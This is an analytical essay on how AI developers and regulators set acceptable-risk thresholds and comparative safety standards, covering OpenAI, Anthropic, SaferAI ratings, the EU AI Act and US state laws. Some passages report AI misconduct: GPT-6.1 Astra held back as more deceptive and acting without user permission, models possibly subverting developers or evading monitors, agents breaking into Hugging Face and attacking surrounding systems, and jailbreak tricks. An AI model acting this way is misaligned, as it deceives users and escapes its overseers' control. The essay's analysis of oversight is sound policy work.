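If the two systems are equally safe, the evaluators need about 30,600 trials of each, or 61,200 in total. They need fewer if they give both systems the same prompts. If half of each system's failures are on prompts where the other also fails, about 15,500 prompts, each given to both systems, are enough, because the shared failures cancel out. Checking the new system against a fixed limit of 1.2% would take about 15,300 trials in total, because the old system doesn't need to be tested. So a relative claim can take more work to prove than an absolute one, even when the developer can easily measure both.

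The margin is an input to the formula. A rise in the harm rate from 1.0% to 1.2% would mean two million extra harms over a billion uses. That might be tolerable if the harm is a rude reply, but not if it is dangerous medical advice. Someone has to decide how much extra harm to allow, so the margin is a risk threshold applied to the difference in harm rates.

Lee and colleagues' main case study shows why it matters what the margin applies to. As in MARIA's case study, an AI model replaces one of two human reviewers. The reviewers score bids for government contracts, a task with no correct scores. On 200 synthetic bids, the average inconsistency was 3.0% for pairs of humans and 2.8% when one reviewer was the AI, a difference of −0.2 points. But Lee and colleagues use 2.8%, not −0.2 points, as the difference when they check the result against their 5% margin.

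If the 5% is a limit on total inconsistency, the test is absolute. If it is a margin on the difference, the AI could raise inconsistency from 3.0% to almost 8.0% and still count as no worse than a human. The measured result is within 5% on either reading, so the mistake probably doesn't change the verdict. It would matter for a system with 7% inconsistency, which would exceed the limit but could still fall within the margin.

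### Why the method fails for rare catastrophes

Non-inferiority tests need far more trials when the harm is rare. If the two systems are equally safe and the margin stays at a fifth of the old system's harm rate p, each system needs about 309/p trials. For a harm that happens once in a million uses, that is 309 million trials per system.

The yearly risks in the invented example are larger than one in a million, but each trial is a year of observing the whole world. Suppose the developer wants to show that release to vetted customers adds less than 0.10 percentage points to the 0.20% yearly risk, and the true addition is 0.05 percentage points. The developer would need to observe about 111,000 years with the release and another 111,000 without it, and a catastrophe in any of those years might end the experiment.

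Developers therefore test something more frequent, such as how often people get dangerous answers past the filters. A non-inferiority test could show that new filters let through hardly more of these answers than the old ones. But to reach a conclusion about catastrophes, developers must also estimate how many groups would try to cause one, how skilled they are and how much one answer would help them. The failure rate also doesn't measure how serious each failure is. The old and new filters might each let through 300 dangerous requests in 30,000, but one of the new failures could be a complete set of instructions for a weapon, while the old failures were all fragments.

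### Safety cases at the AI Security Institute and OpenAI

Researchers at the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests frontier models, helped develop an early template for safety cases about a model's hacking ability. According to Lee and colleagues, developers can use the template to argue that a model has no unacceptable offensive cyber capability, based on narrower claims that evaluations can support. The developer still has to decide what makes a capability unacceptable.

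The AI Security Institute can advise developers on what a safety case must show about acceptable risk, but it is not seeking to mandate requirements, according to its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026). The institute warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development itself, and offers to help the industry improve its practices, which could later inform formal standards.

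On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Ideally, these documents would be as good as safety cases, which OpenAI calls "an aspirational north star". OpenAI admits that it will be hard to match the rigor of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI ability brings unexpected complexity.

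The guidelines cover only training, not deployment inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Under them, developers should track whether a model can tell it is being tested, and set levels at which this ability would block further work. Such a level is a useful threshold because a model that recognises tests may behave better in them than elsewhere. But it applies to only one warning sign, and a model below it could still be dangerous for other reasons.

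OpenAI proposes to rely on senior managers for the overall decision. According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, several of them, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and any one could veto the run. Separate vetoes make it harder for one enthusiastic manager to push a run through. But each manager still has to decide how much risk justifies a veto, and two careful people could disagree about the same safety case. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi (Zvi Mowshowitz) called the full guidelines "a good aspirational list" and far better than current practice, but doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

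OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, extends the reviews to deployment. A model goes through research in a sealed environment, use by OpenAI's own staff, and release to outsiders, and it needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. At each stage the company judges whether its combined protections are "sufficient" for the model's capabilities and access. An internal advisory group may review these judgments, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

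Reviewing by stage is sensible because a model too risky to release may be safe enough to study in isolation, where the company can collect evidence for the next review. "Sufficient" is an acceptance criterion stated in words rather than numbers, much like the rule in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* that the company won't deploy highly capable models until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. An outsider could check that a review took place, but would struggle to tell whether it reached the right answer.

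These judgments can still stop a release. In September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, according to its head of safety systems, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and more inclined to push ahead without the user's permission (Wall Street Journal, quoted by thezvi). Like a marginal claim, her explanation compares the new model with the old one. A company that made this comparison a general rule for releases would need to allow some margin, since a new model will often be slightly worse than the last on at least one test.

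Outside assessors may make some of OpenAI's claims more precise. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that four organisations signed agreements with the company on 16 November, and that their first assessments will complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. They will assess four claims: that training did not reward such subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

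The third claim is about what has already happened, so one confirmed attempt would refute it. No one can judge the fourth without a number. If monitors detect 99% of attempts and a model makes a thousand, about ten will go unnoticed, and OpenAI would have to decide whether ten is few enough.

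## How AI companies combine comparisons and thresholds

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies each promised to set a threshold at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below that threshold.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* lists twelve companies that went on to publish a framework and six that had promised one but not published it, including France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu AI.

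### What the published frameworks supply

For that evaluation, researchers at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company scores 0% on a criterion it never mentions and 100% on one it meets in exemplary detail. A commitment worded "we will" scores higher than one worded "we may consider". The table gives the results for seven of the companies.

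| Company | Overall score | Score for analysing and evaluating risk |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 17% |
| Best score on each criterion, combined | 54% | 39% |

The right-hand column covers setting a limit on risk and making that limit measurable. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will tolerate, even though SaferAI would have accepted a limit stated in words, such as a scenario the company would not allow. Companies often write about "severe" or "acceptable" risk without giving a measurable condition, and none publishes the probabilities of the risks it has identified.

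OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. This definition specifies how severe the harm must be, but a risk threshold also needs a probability and a time period.

Most of the companies set capability thresholds instead and attach safeguards to them. SaferAI's researchers point out that a company with no stated risk tolerance still sets one through the safeguards it chooses, but that this tolerance is hard for outsiders to examine. They also found that several companies measure their risk against competitors', which could let standards weaken across the industry.

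These scores measure what companies wrote in their frameworks, so a careful company with a short framework would score badly. SaferAI also checked whether a company had made each commitment, not how good the commitment was, so a company could set its capability thresholds far too high and still score well. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The finding that limits are missing is more reliable than the rankings, since anyone can check the text for a limit.

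The case of xAI, which makes the Grok models, suggests why a company might prefer to leave thresholds out. Its draft framework included specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests. The final framework, published in August, had no such thresholds. This sequence doesn't prove that xAI removed them because of Grok 4's results, but someone who read only the final version wouldn't learn that the model had exceeded them.

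Meta and Google DeepMind scored almost the same overall, for different reasons. Meta describes in unusual detail the attacks it wants to prevent, such as a fully automated break-in at a large company that follows the best security practices. It includes a danger in its framework only if it is "net new", among other conditions, so a comparison with what people could already do determines which risks get a threshold. OpenAI also requires dangers to be net new. Google DeepMind covers more kinds of danger than any other company on the list, including manipulation, but leaves itself more discretion about what it will do.

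### Anthropic's policy up to 2025

Anthropic has moved furthest from a fixed limit and has explained why. The first version of its policy, from September 2023, consisted of if-then commitments. If a model reached a stated capability, such as being able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would apply a stated set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined until it knew more about the models that would need them.

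Through version 2.2, in May 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy aimed to keep the risk from the company's models at acceptable levels, but it let a comparison with other developers override that absolute standard. If another developer reached one of the policy's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because its models would then add little to the overall risk. If it did so, it would also have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act.

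Anthropic has used ASL-3 safeguards on the relevant models since May 2025. Anthropic (2026) says the ASL-3 requirements led it to develop better classifiers, which are programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. This is the company's own account, but it fits the argument that setting a limit in advance makes people do work they might otherwise postpone.

Anthropic could also rewrite its limits. According to Anthropic's change log (2026), the company finished one round of tests three days late and then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work. The original policy referred to a sixfold buffer, intended to make tests give warning well before a model reached a dangerous level. Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area weren't designed to establish the buffer, and that its methods couldn't predict one with confidence.

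In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the security part of that standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It called this a minor revision. None of these changes seems to have been very dangerous, and we know about them because Anthropic published them. But they show how a company can make a capability threshold easier to meet without moving it, by changing the tests or safeguards that go with it.

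### What changed in version 3.0

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. Version 3.0 has two lists of safeguards. The first contains those that Anthropic plans to adopt regardless of what other companies do. The second, more ambitious list matches capabilities to the safeguards that Anthropic thinks would adequately manage the risks if the whole industry adopted them. Under the old policy, Anthropic itself would have had to meet requirements like those on the second list.

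Two new documents accompany the lists. Anthropic sets public goals and grades its own progress in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, but says these are not hard commitments. It also plans to publish Risk Reports every three to six months, in which it assesses the overall risk from its models and describes any gap between its own safeguards and the ones it recommends for the industry. The policy also distinguishes the absolute risk from Anthropic's marginal contribution to it.

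Three revisions followed by the end of May. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified one of its thresholds, AI doubling the pace of AI progress. It meant doubling the speed at which AI capabilities improve, but readers could have thought it meant doubling researchers' productivity. The difference is large, because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for computing power.

Version 3.2 lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that chooses some of Anthropic's directors, request an external review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

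### The argument over a binding limit

One of the reasons Anthropic gives for the rewrite is that its capability thresholds turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't easily argue that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't establish that the risk is high, and an extensive laboratory trial was also inconclusive. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before the trials finish.

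The same thing happened with AI research. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, which is roughly the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. Anthropic conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like.

A threshold is harder to use when it is unclear whether a model has crossed it, but Anthropic had already handled this, as with Claude Opus 4, by applying the stricter safeguards anyway. Anthropic had hoped the thresholds would persuade other companies and governments to act, and its main complaint is that uncertain results don't.

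A more serious difficulty is that, although Anthropic could meet ASL-3 by itself, it thinks the higher levels might be impossible without help. It cites a RAND report, which concluded that protecting model weights from the most capable government hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require assistance from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it was sure to comply, but says that this would have undermined the policy.

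Under a strict limit, a company that can't afford the required safeguards has to stop. Anthropic responds with its collective-action argument that if a careful developer stops alone, the least careful ones may set the pace of development. Anthropic adds that governments have moved slowly and now emphasize competitiveness over safety, so it can't count on them to stop everyone else.

Critics responded that the company had removed the most important part of the policy. Semafor, a news site, reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Transformer, a publication about AI, headlined its article "The end of voluntary pauses". Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. But it would have that freedom without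 any policy, and outsiders cannot hold it to a pause it has not committed to.

The critics are right that the default has changed. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to meet its own standard unless it could show that a rival had made the standard futile. If Semafor's account is correct, the company now has to be ahead of its rivals before the policy requires it to pause. A developer in a close race would rarely meet that condition, even though that is when it would be most tempted to cut corners. But the old limit was less firm than some of its admirers believed, because it had an exception for rivals and Anthropic could amend it.

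The collective-action argument also supports less than Anthropic concludes from it. If the company is right that the world would be more dangerous if it withdrew, then its marginal risk, measured against a world without its models, is negative, and it would meet any limit on marginal risk, however strict. The argument is therefore a good reason to replace a limit on absolute risk with one on marginal risk, but it is no reason to avoid a marginal limit, unless the company suspects that its marginal risk might be positive.

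A practical objection to such a limit is that nobody can measure the marginal risk well enough for it to work, since the estimate would depend on guesses about how rivals would behave if Anthropic stopped. But the collective-action argument depends on the same guesses.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI kept a fixed standard in its own policy and wrote a comparison into it as an exception. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced that the company might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI attached four conditions:

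- It would rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had changed.
- It would publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It would judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It would keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

The Decoder, a technology news site, summarised the third condition as a requirement that overall risk does not increase. The word "meaningfully" makes the condition weaker, in effect a marginal threshold without a number. The public acknowledgement is the only part that outsiders can easily check. It is valuable because a company that has to announce that it is weakening its safeguards will probably weaken them less often. Even so, matching a rival can raise the total risk when the company believes that it hasn't.

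Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". These levels are not directly comparable, because the old limit applied to a model's rating after safeguards, while "High" and "Critical" in the 2025 framework describe what a model can do before safeguards. A model with Critical capability and excellent safeguards might therefore be less dangerous than a model rated High with no safeguards.

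OpenAI has since promised to revise the framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, called for an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current version, but did not mention the clause about rivals. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no new Preparedness Framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for legal compliance, the Preparedness Framework still governs the company's own approach to the gravest risks. The clause therefore appears to still be in place, though OpenAI could drop it from the revision.

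### The restricted release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI first used the top level of its framework with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, the company decided that it could not rule out that the model had a Critical level of ability in cybersecurity. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI paused any work with the model that did not meet new security requirements before reaching a final view. Anthropic took the same precaution when its own test results were ambiguous.

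A model counts as Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence that persuaded the company. Astra built a series of exploits that took over a computer when its browser opened a web page. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. In another test, it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

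On 1 September OpenAI designated its Astra model as Critical. Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails* noted that the Critical threshold had been theoretical until then. OpenAI released Astra two days later. The company's *Safety overview* (2026) called Astra the most capable model OpenAI had broadly deployed.

The framework requires stronger safeguards for a model that reaches Critical but does not forbid deploying it, so the release was consistent with the framework. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It gave the public a version that refuses dangerous requests. At first, it allowed only a small group of testers to use the model for advanced cybersecurity work, with wider access for defenders to follow. In the invented example, this would combine a guarded public release with a less guarded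 release to vetted customers.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI admitted the limits would also block some legitimate work by businesses and government agencies trying to fix their own weaknesses. OpenAI was therefore willing to give up some benefits to reduce the risk, but it published no calculation of how much benefit a given reduction in risk was worth.

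Much of the published evidence that the safeguards were good enough compares Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused disallowed cyber requests that used tricks to get past its training | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to attack surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task | 56% | 0% |

These are large improvements, but refusal rates alone don't show that Astra is less dangerous than Sol. Sol failed to refuse 41% of the requests and Astra 8.5%, so Sol failed 4.8 times as often. If attackers made the same number of attempts with each model, Astra would be riskier if a successful attempt with it did more than 4.8 times as much damage as one with Sol. That is conceivable, since OpenAI describes Astra as much better at finding and exploiting flaws.

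The refusals also don't establish an acceptable level of risk. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. The true chance should be lower, because OpenAI also uses classifiers, monitors accounts and applies stricter rules to users it considers risky. A reader would need to know how well all these safeguards work together, and how often they can fail before the risk is no longer "sufficiently" small.

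The second row of the table comes from a simulation that OpenAI designed after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. The simulation had no production safeguards, and OpenAI cautions that the figures don't describe normal use. OpenAI ran this test itself, but its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also covers outside evaluations of the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) by the AI Security Institute and Apollo Research.

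OpenAI used both a threshold and comparisons in the decision, at different stages. Astra needed extra protection under a precise capability threshold that OpenAI had written more than a year earlier, and the company delayed parts of the model's development and release to provide it. OpenAI made a qualitative judgment that this protection was enough, and supported it largely with comparisons. But it decided much of what "sufficiently minimize" meant only after it had built the model. OpenAI's announcement did not cite any competitor's model as a justification, so the clause about competitors seems to have played no part in the decision.

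### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision in September to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify. The company's head of safety systems explained it by comparing the new model's deceptiveness and unauthorised actions with those of GPT-6 Astra. In November, OpenAI instead described the decision in terms of a standard, saying that it holds back such models when it needs "more time to meet our safety standards".

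The two explanations are compatible, because OpenAI may have a standard that GPT-6 Astra met and its successor did not. But they imply different decisions in other cases. If GPT-6.1 Astra had been exactly as deceptive as GPT-6 Astra, a rule against getting worse would have allowed its release, but a standard that became stricter as models became more capable might not have. Conversely, a fixed standard could have allowed a slightly more deceptive model if GPT-6 Astra had passed by a wide enough margin.

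A simple ranking could have produced the same result. OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, so it could keep selling the safer model and lose only the improvements in the new one. The choice would have been much harder if the alternative had been to sell nothing. OpenAI still went ahead with another model of the same generation, GPT-6.1 Terra, and published its safety results on 26 October.

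The training pauses are better evidence that OpenAI will accept a loss to meet a standard. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It now monitors the models' use of tools during training and testing. It estimates that this monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. This is a fixed rule that an auditor could check, although it concerns a warning sign and not the total risk.

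OpenAI made these pauses without waiting for its competitors, which suggests that a leading company can withstand a pause of a few weeks. Anthropic's argument concerns much longer and more expensive restraint, and OpenAI seems to share the worry. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, OpenAI has called on leading developers to agree on capability thresholds and to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one, so that cautious companies don't lose business to reckless ones. It proposed to measure progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and to begin by requiring proof that developers can monitor a model's behaviour well enough. If someone could enforce it, a shared rule would prevent companies from using a rival's weaker safeguards as an excuse.

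## What laws and official codes require

A government could make every company follow the kind of shared rule that OpenAI proposes. But the AI laws that Europe and the United States have adopted so far rarely set a limit on risk. They mostly require each company to decide how much risk is acceptable, write down that limit and act on it.

### Acceptable risk under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for specialised systems and general-purpose models. Article 9 applies to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or forms part of a medical device. Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the provider must manage risks so that the residual risk from each hazard, and the system's overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable". The article sets no numerical threshold and doesn't specify who judges whether the risk is acceptable.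 The provider runs the risk management process, so it judges first, and the authorities can disagree later.

The provider must also eliminate or reduce risks "as far as technically feasible" through design. This could be stricter than ALARP, which lets an operator skip a safety measure whose cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Read literally, the requirement might make the maker of a hiring tool spend millions to prevent one wrongful rejection a year. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* interprets "acceptable residual risk" through the principles of precaution, proportionality and ALARP, which would let providers take cost into account.

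Providers must test their systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they define beforehand. The maker of the hiring tool might decide that it may wrongly reject at most 2% of qualified applicants. This limits the error rate but not the total harm, because 2% is 20 wrongful rejections among 1,000 qualified applicants and 20,000 among a million. Article 9 doesn't mention comparison with other systems. The provider could cite human recruiters' error rate to defend the 2% limit, but having a lower one wouldn't automatically make the risk acceptable.

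If the risk isn't acceptable, the provider must reduce it or keep the system off the market. National authorities can order a withdrawal and fine large companies up to €15m or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

None of this applies yet, because in July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that the delay covers the part of the Act that contains Article 9. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and from 2 August 2028 for those in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The law firm CMS attributes the delay to late standards and guidance and to slow progress in setting up national authorities.

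### Risk tiers in the Code of Practice

The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must assess and mitigate "systemic risks" (large-scale dangers specific to such models), but the Act doesn't specify how much mitigation is enough. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the safety chapter of the Code of Practice the clearest account so far of what the EU expects.

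The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) leaves the acceptable level to the developer but restricts the form it can take. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers, based on what a model can do, for four dangers:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

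The Code requires capability thresholds for these dangers and makes other measures optional, including risk thresholds, which are based on estimates of the risk itself.

For biological weapons, a developer might base its tiers on how much a model raises a group's chance of success, with the first tier below two percentage points, the second from two to ten, and the third above ten. The developer would have to describe the safeguards each tier requires and estimate when one of its models will exceed the highest tier any of them has reached.

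At least one tier must lie above the model's current abilities. A developer could meet that requirement by adding a tier just above each new model's abilities, so the Code also requires developers to justify how their tiers keep the risk acceptable. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models, can then dispute that justification.

The developer must judge the overall risk as well as the risk from each danger. Suppose it accepts up to 0.10 percentage points of yearly risk from any one danger, and its model adds 0.08 from each of the four. Each danger is within the limit, but together they add about 0.32 points, and the developer would need to argue that this total is acceptable too.

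A signatory may proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. If it doesn't, or if it can foresee that they will soon become unacceptable, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary.

The developer judges for itself whether it has met this firm rule. It must give the AI Office a report justifying its decision by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if it has supplied an interim report and the office considers it to be acting in good faith. The Code doesn't require the office to approve the release first. The report must also list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. A developer might write that its justification assumes no more than ten groups a year will attempt a biological attack. If it later learns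 of twenty, it has to revise the report.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls began in August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. Developers that don't sign the Code can show in other ways that they obey the Act, and signing doesn't prove that a developer has complied.

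The Act may also not cover dangers that arise before release. Stijn Huijts, of the law firm Geradin Partners, argues that the Act generally excludes internal research models and pre-market testing, so an accident in a controlled test could fall outside the rules. The Code covers decisions about whether to continue development, but only for companies that choose to sign it.

### Similarly safe models and competitors

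The Code lets a developer do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For example, the developer doesn't need independent outside testing for dangers where the model meets this standard. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives an example using three Claude models. A company that had demonstrated the safety of Opus, the largest, and put similar safeguards on Sonnet and Haiku would have little extra to do for the smaller two.

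A model can serve as a reference only if it was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, or if its developer has completed the full assessment, found the risks acceptable and reported to the AI Office. There must also be no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The new model must not create materially different ways of causing harm. It also must not score higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible error and minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. Its developer must know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk.

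These conditions address the main weakness of GAMAB, which lets a new system pass by matching an old one that nobody ever judged acceptable. The exception is the older models, which can serve as references without a full assessment. If a reference model loses its status, perhaps because criminals find a way to misuse it, the developer has six months to find another reference or do the work it skipped.

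The minor gains could add up if each new model became the reference for the next. But a developer can use a newer model as a reference only after finding its risks acceptable, so fixed tiers would eventually stop the growth unless the developer raised the tiers.

A competitor's closed model will seldom be a practical reference, because the developer needs "sufficient visibility" into the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards, and competitors keep many of these details secret. The Code assumes that a developer has this visibility into its own models, and into any other model if it has everything needed for a full assessment, including the weights. For a competitor's closed model, the developer would have to justify that it knows enough and leave a wide safety margin for what it doesn't know.

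It is less clear whether a developer may cite competitors when it first decides how much risk is acceptable. Williams and colleagues found the EU rules ambiguous about this for safety risks. The Code's wording supports both answers. A developer must find the risks "stemming from the model" acceptable, and a rival's carelessness doesn't make the developer's own model less dangerous. But the Code describes the cyber danger partly as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for attackers, and a developer could argue that a rival's unguarded model has already lowered them. The Code doesn't specify a baseline for measuring how much a model lowers those barriers.

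The Code does allow a comparison when the risk is theft. It exempts a model from its security requirements if the model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it. But the downloadable model doesn't have to be acceptably safe, so one reckless release could exempt many other companies from these requirements. It is also unclear how the exemption applies to a model that is weaker overall than the downloadable one but better at biology.

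### American laws and guidance

California and New York regulate frontier developers mainly by making them publish their plans. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to amend it. At the federal level, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers a voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023).

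| Instrument | Who sets the acceptable level | Form of the level | If a model exceeds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The developer | Thresholds of its own choice | It must follow its own framework or face fines of up to $1m per violation |
| RAISE Act as passed | The legislature, with courts interpreting it | "Unreasonable risk" | It may not deploy the model |
| RAISE Act as amended | The developer | Thresholds of its own choice | It must follow its own framework or face fines of up to $1m, then $3m for later violations |
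| NIST framework | The organisation using it | Any | NIST advises it to stop until it can manage the risk |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a biological attack. These figures determine which dangers a large developer's framework must cover, but they don't set a maximum probability for the harm.

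The law also excludes risks from information that people could already get, in much the same form, from a public source other than a general-purpose AI model. A developer can therefore cite a textbook, but not a rival's chatbot, to take a risk off the list of catastrophic risks. This makes the comparison a pre-AI baseline in Alaga and Chen's sense, but it doesn't determine how much of the remaining risk developers may take.

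Fining companies that break their own frameworks gives their promises legal force, but it also encourages vague promises. It is much harder to show that a company broke a promise to consider suitable safeguards than a promise to halt at a precise threshold.

New York's original bill would have banned a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1bn in damage. The developer could not have weakened that standard by rewriting its framework. The amended law, which takes effect in January 2027, drops the ban and largely follows California's approach.

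Courts might have interpreted "unreasonable" as they sometimes do in negligence cases, by asking whether a precaution costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. The invented developer could then reasonably skip its $1.5bn filter if the catastrophe would cost $1,000bn, but not if it would cost $5,000bn. The ban would then have required companies to weigh costs against risks, and a judge would have checked their figures, perhaps only after a disaster. Developers could fairly complain that they wouldn't know in advance how much the judge would assume a catastrophe costs.

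In its AI risk management framework, NIST leaves risk tolerance to each organisation and expects it to depend on context, including any laws that apply. But it advises organisations to stop development and deployment where risks are unacceptable, such as when catastrophic risks are present. In the invented example, release to vetted customers adds 0.05 points of catastrophic risk a year. Without a threshold of acceptable risk, the developer can't tell whether that is enough for NIST's advice to apply.

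### A human driver as the legal standard

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses comparisons to set the safety threshold for driverless cars. The transport secretary can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person controlling it. The transport secretary must also write a statement of safety principles, which must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and roads safer than they would be without those vehicles. The government can suspend or withdraw authorisation if a vehicle no longer meets the requirements.

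A careful and competent driver is safer than the average one. Suppose all drivers together have ten serious crashes over some distance, and drunk or reckless drivers cause four of them while covering a tenth of the distance. The careful drivers have the other six over nine tenths of the distance, so they would have about 6.7 over the full distance. A driverless car that would have eight over that distance is safer than the average driver but fails the British standard. The standard is hard to apply precisely because crash statistics often don't show how carefully people were driving.

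The aim of safer roads overall takes into account that total crashes can rise even when crashes per mile fall. If driverless cars replaced every human driver and crashed 20% less often per mile, but cheap rides increased the distance travelled by 30%, there would be 4% more crashes.

Germany's ethics commission on automated driving, which the transport ministry appointed, proposed a similar principle in 2017. The commission held that a government can justify licensing automated systems only if they are expected to reduce harm compared with human driving, which it called a positive balance of risks. The principle is ethical guidance, not a statute. It could allow a car that causes a few accidents no human would cause, as long as the car prevents a larger number of ordinary accidents.

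EU rules from 2022 on approving fully automated vehicles give an indicative limit of one death per ten million hours of operation, based on accident data for existing vehicles. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar forms of transport.

The human baseline is stable mainly because carmakers can't make careful human drivers worse by releasing a more dangerous car. A baseline made up of competitors' AI models changes as soon as a developer releases a more dangerous model. Human driving also changes slowly, and governments have recorded crashes for decades. British judges already know the standard, since the criminal law on dangerous driving compares the accused with a competent and careful driver.

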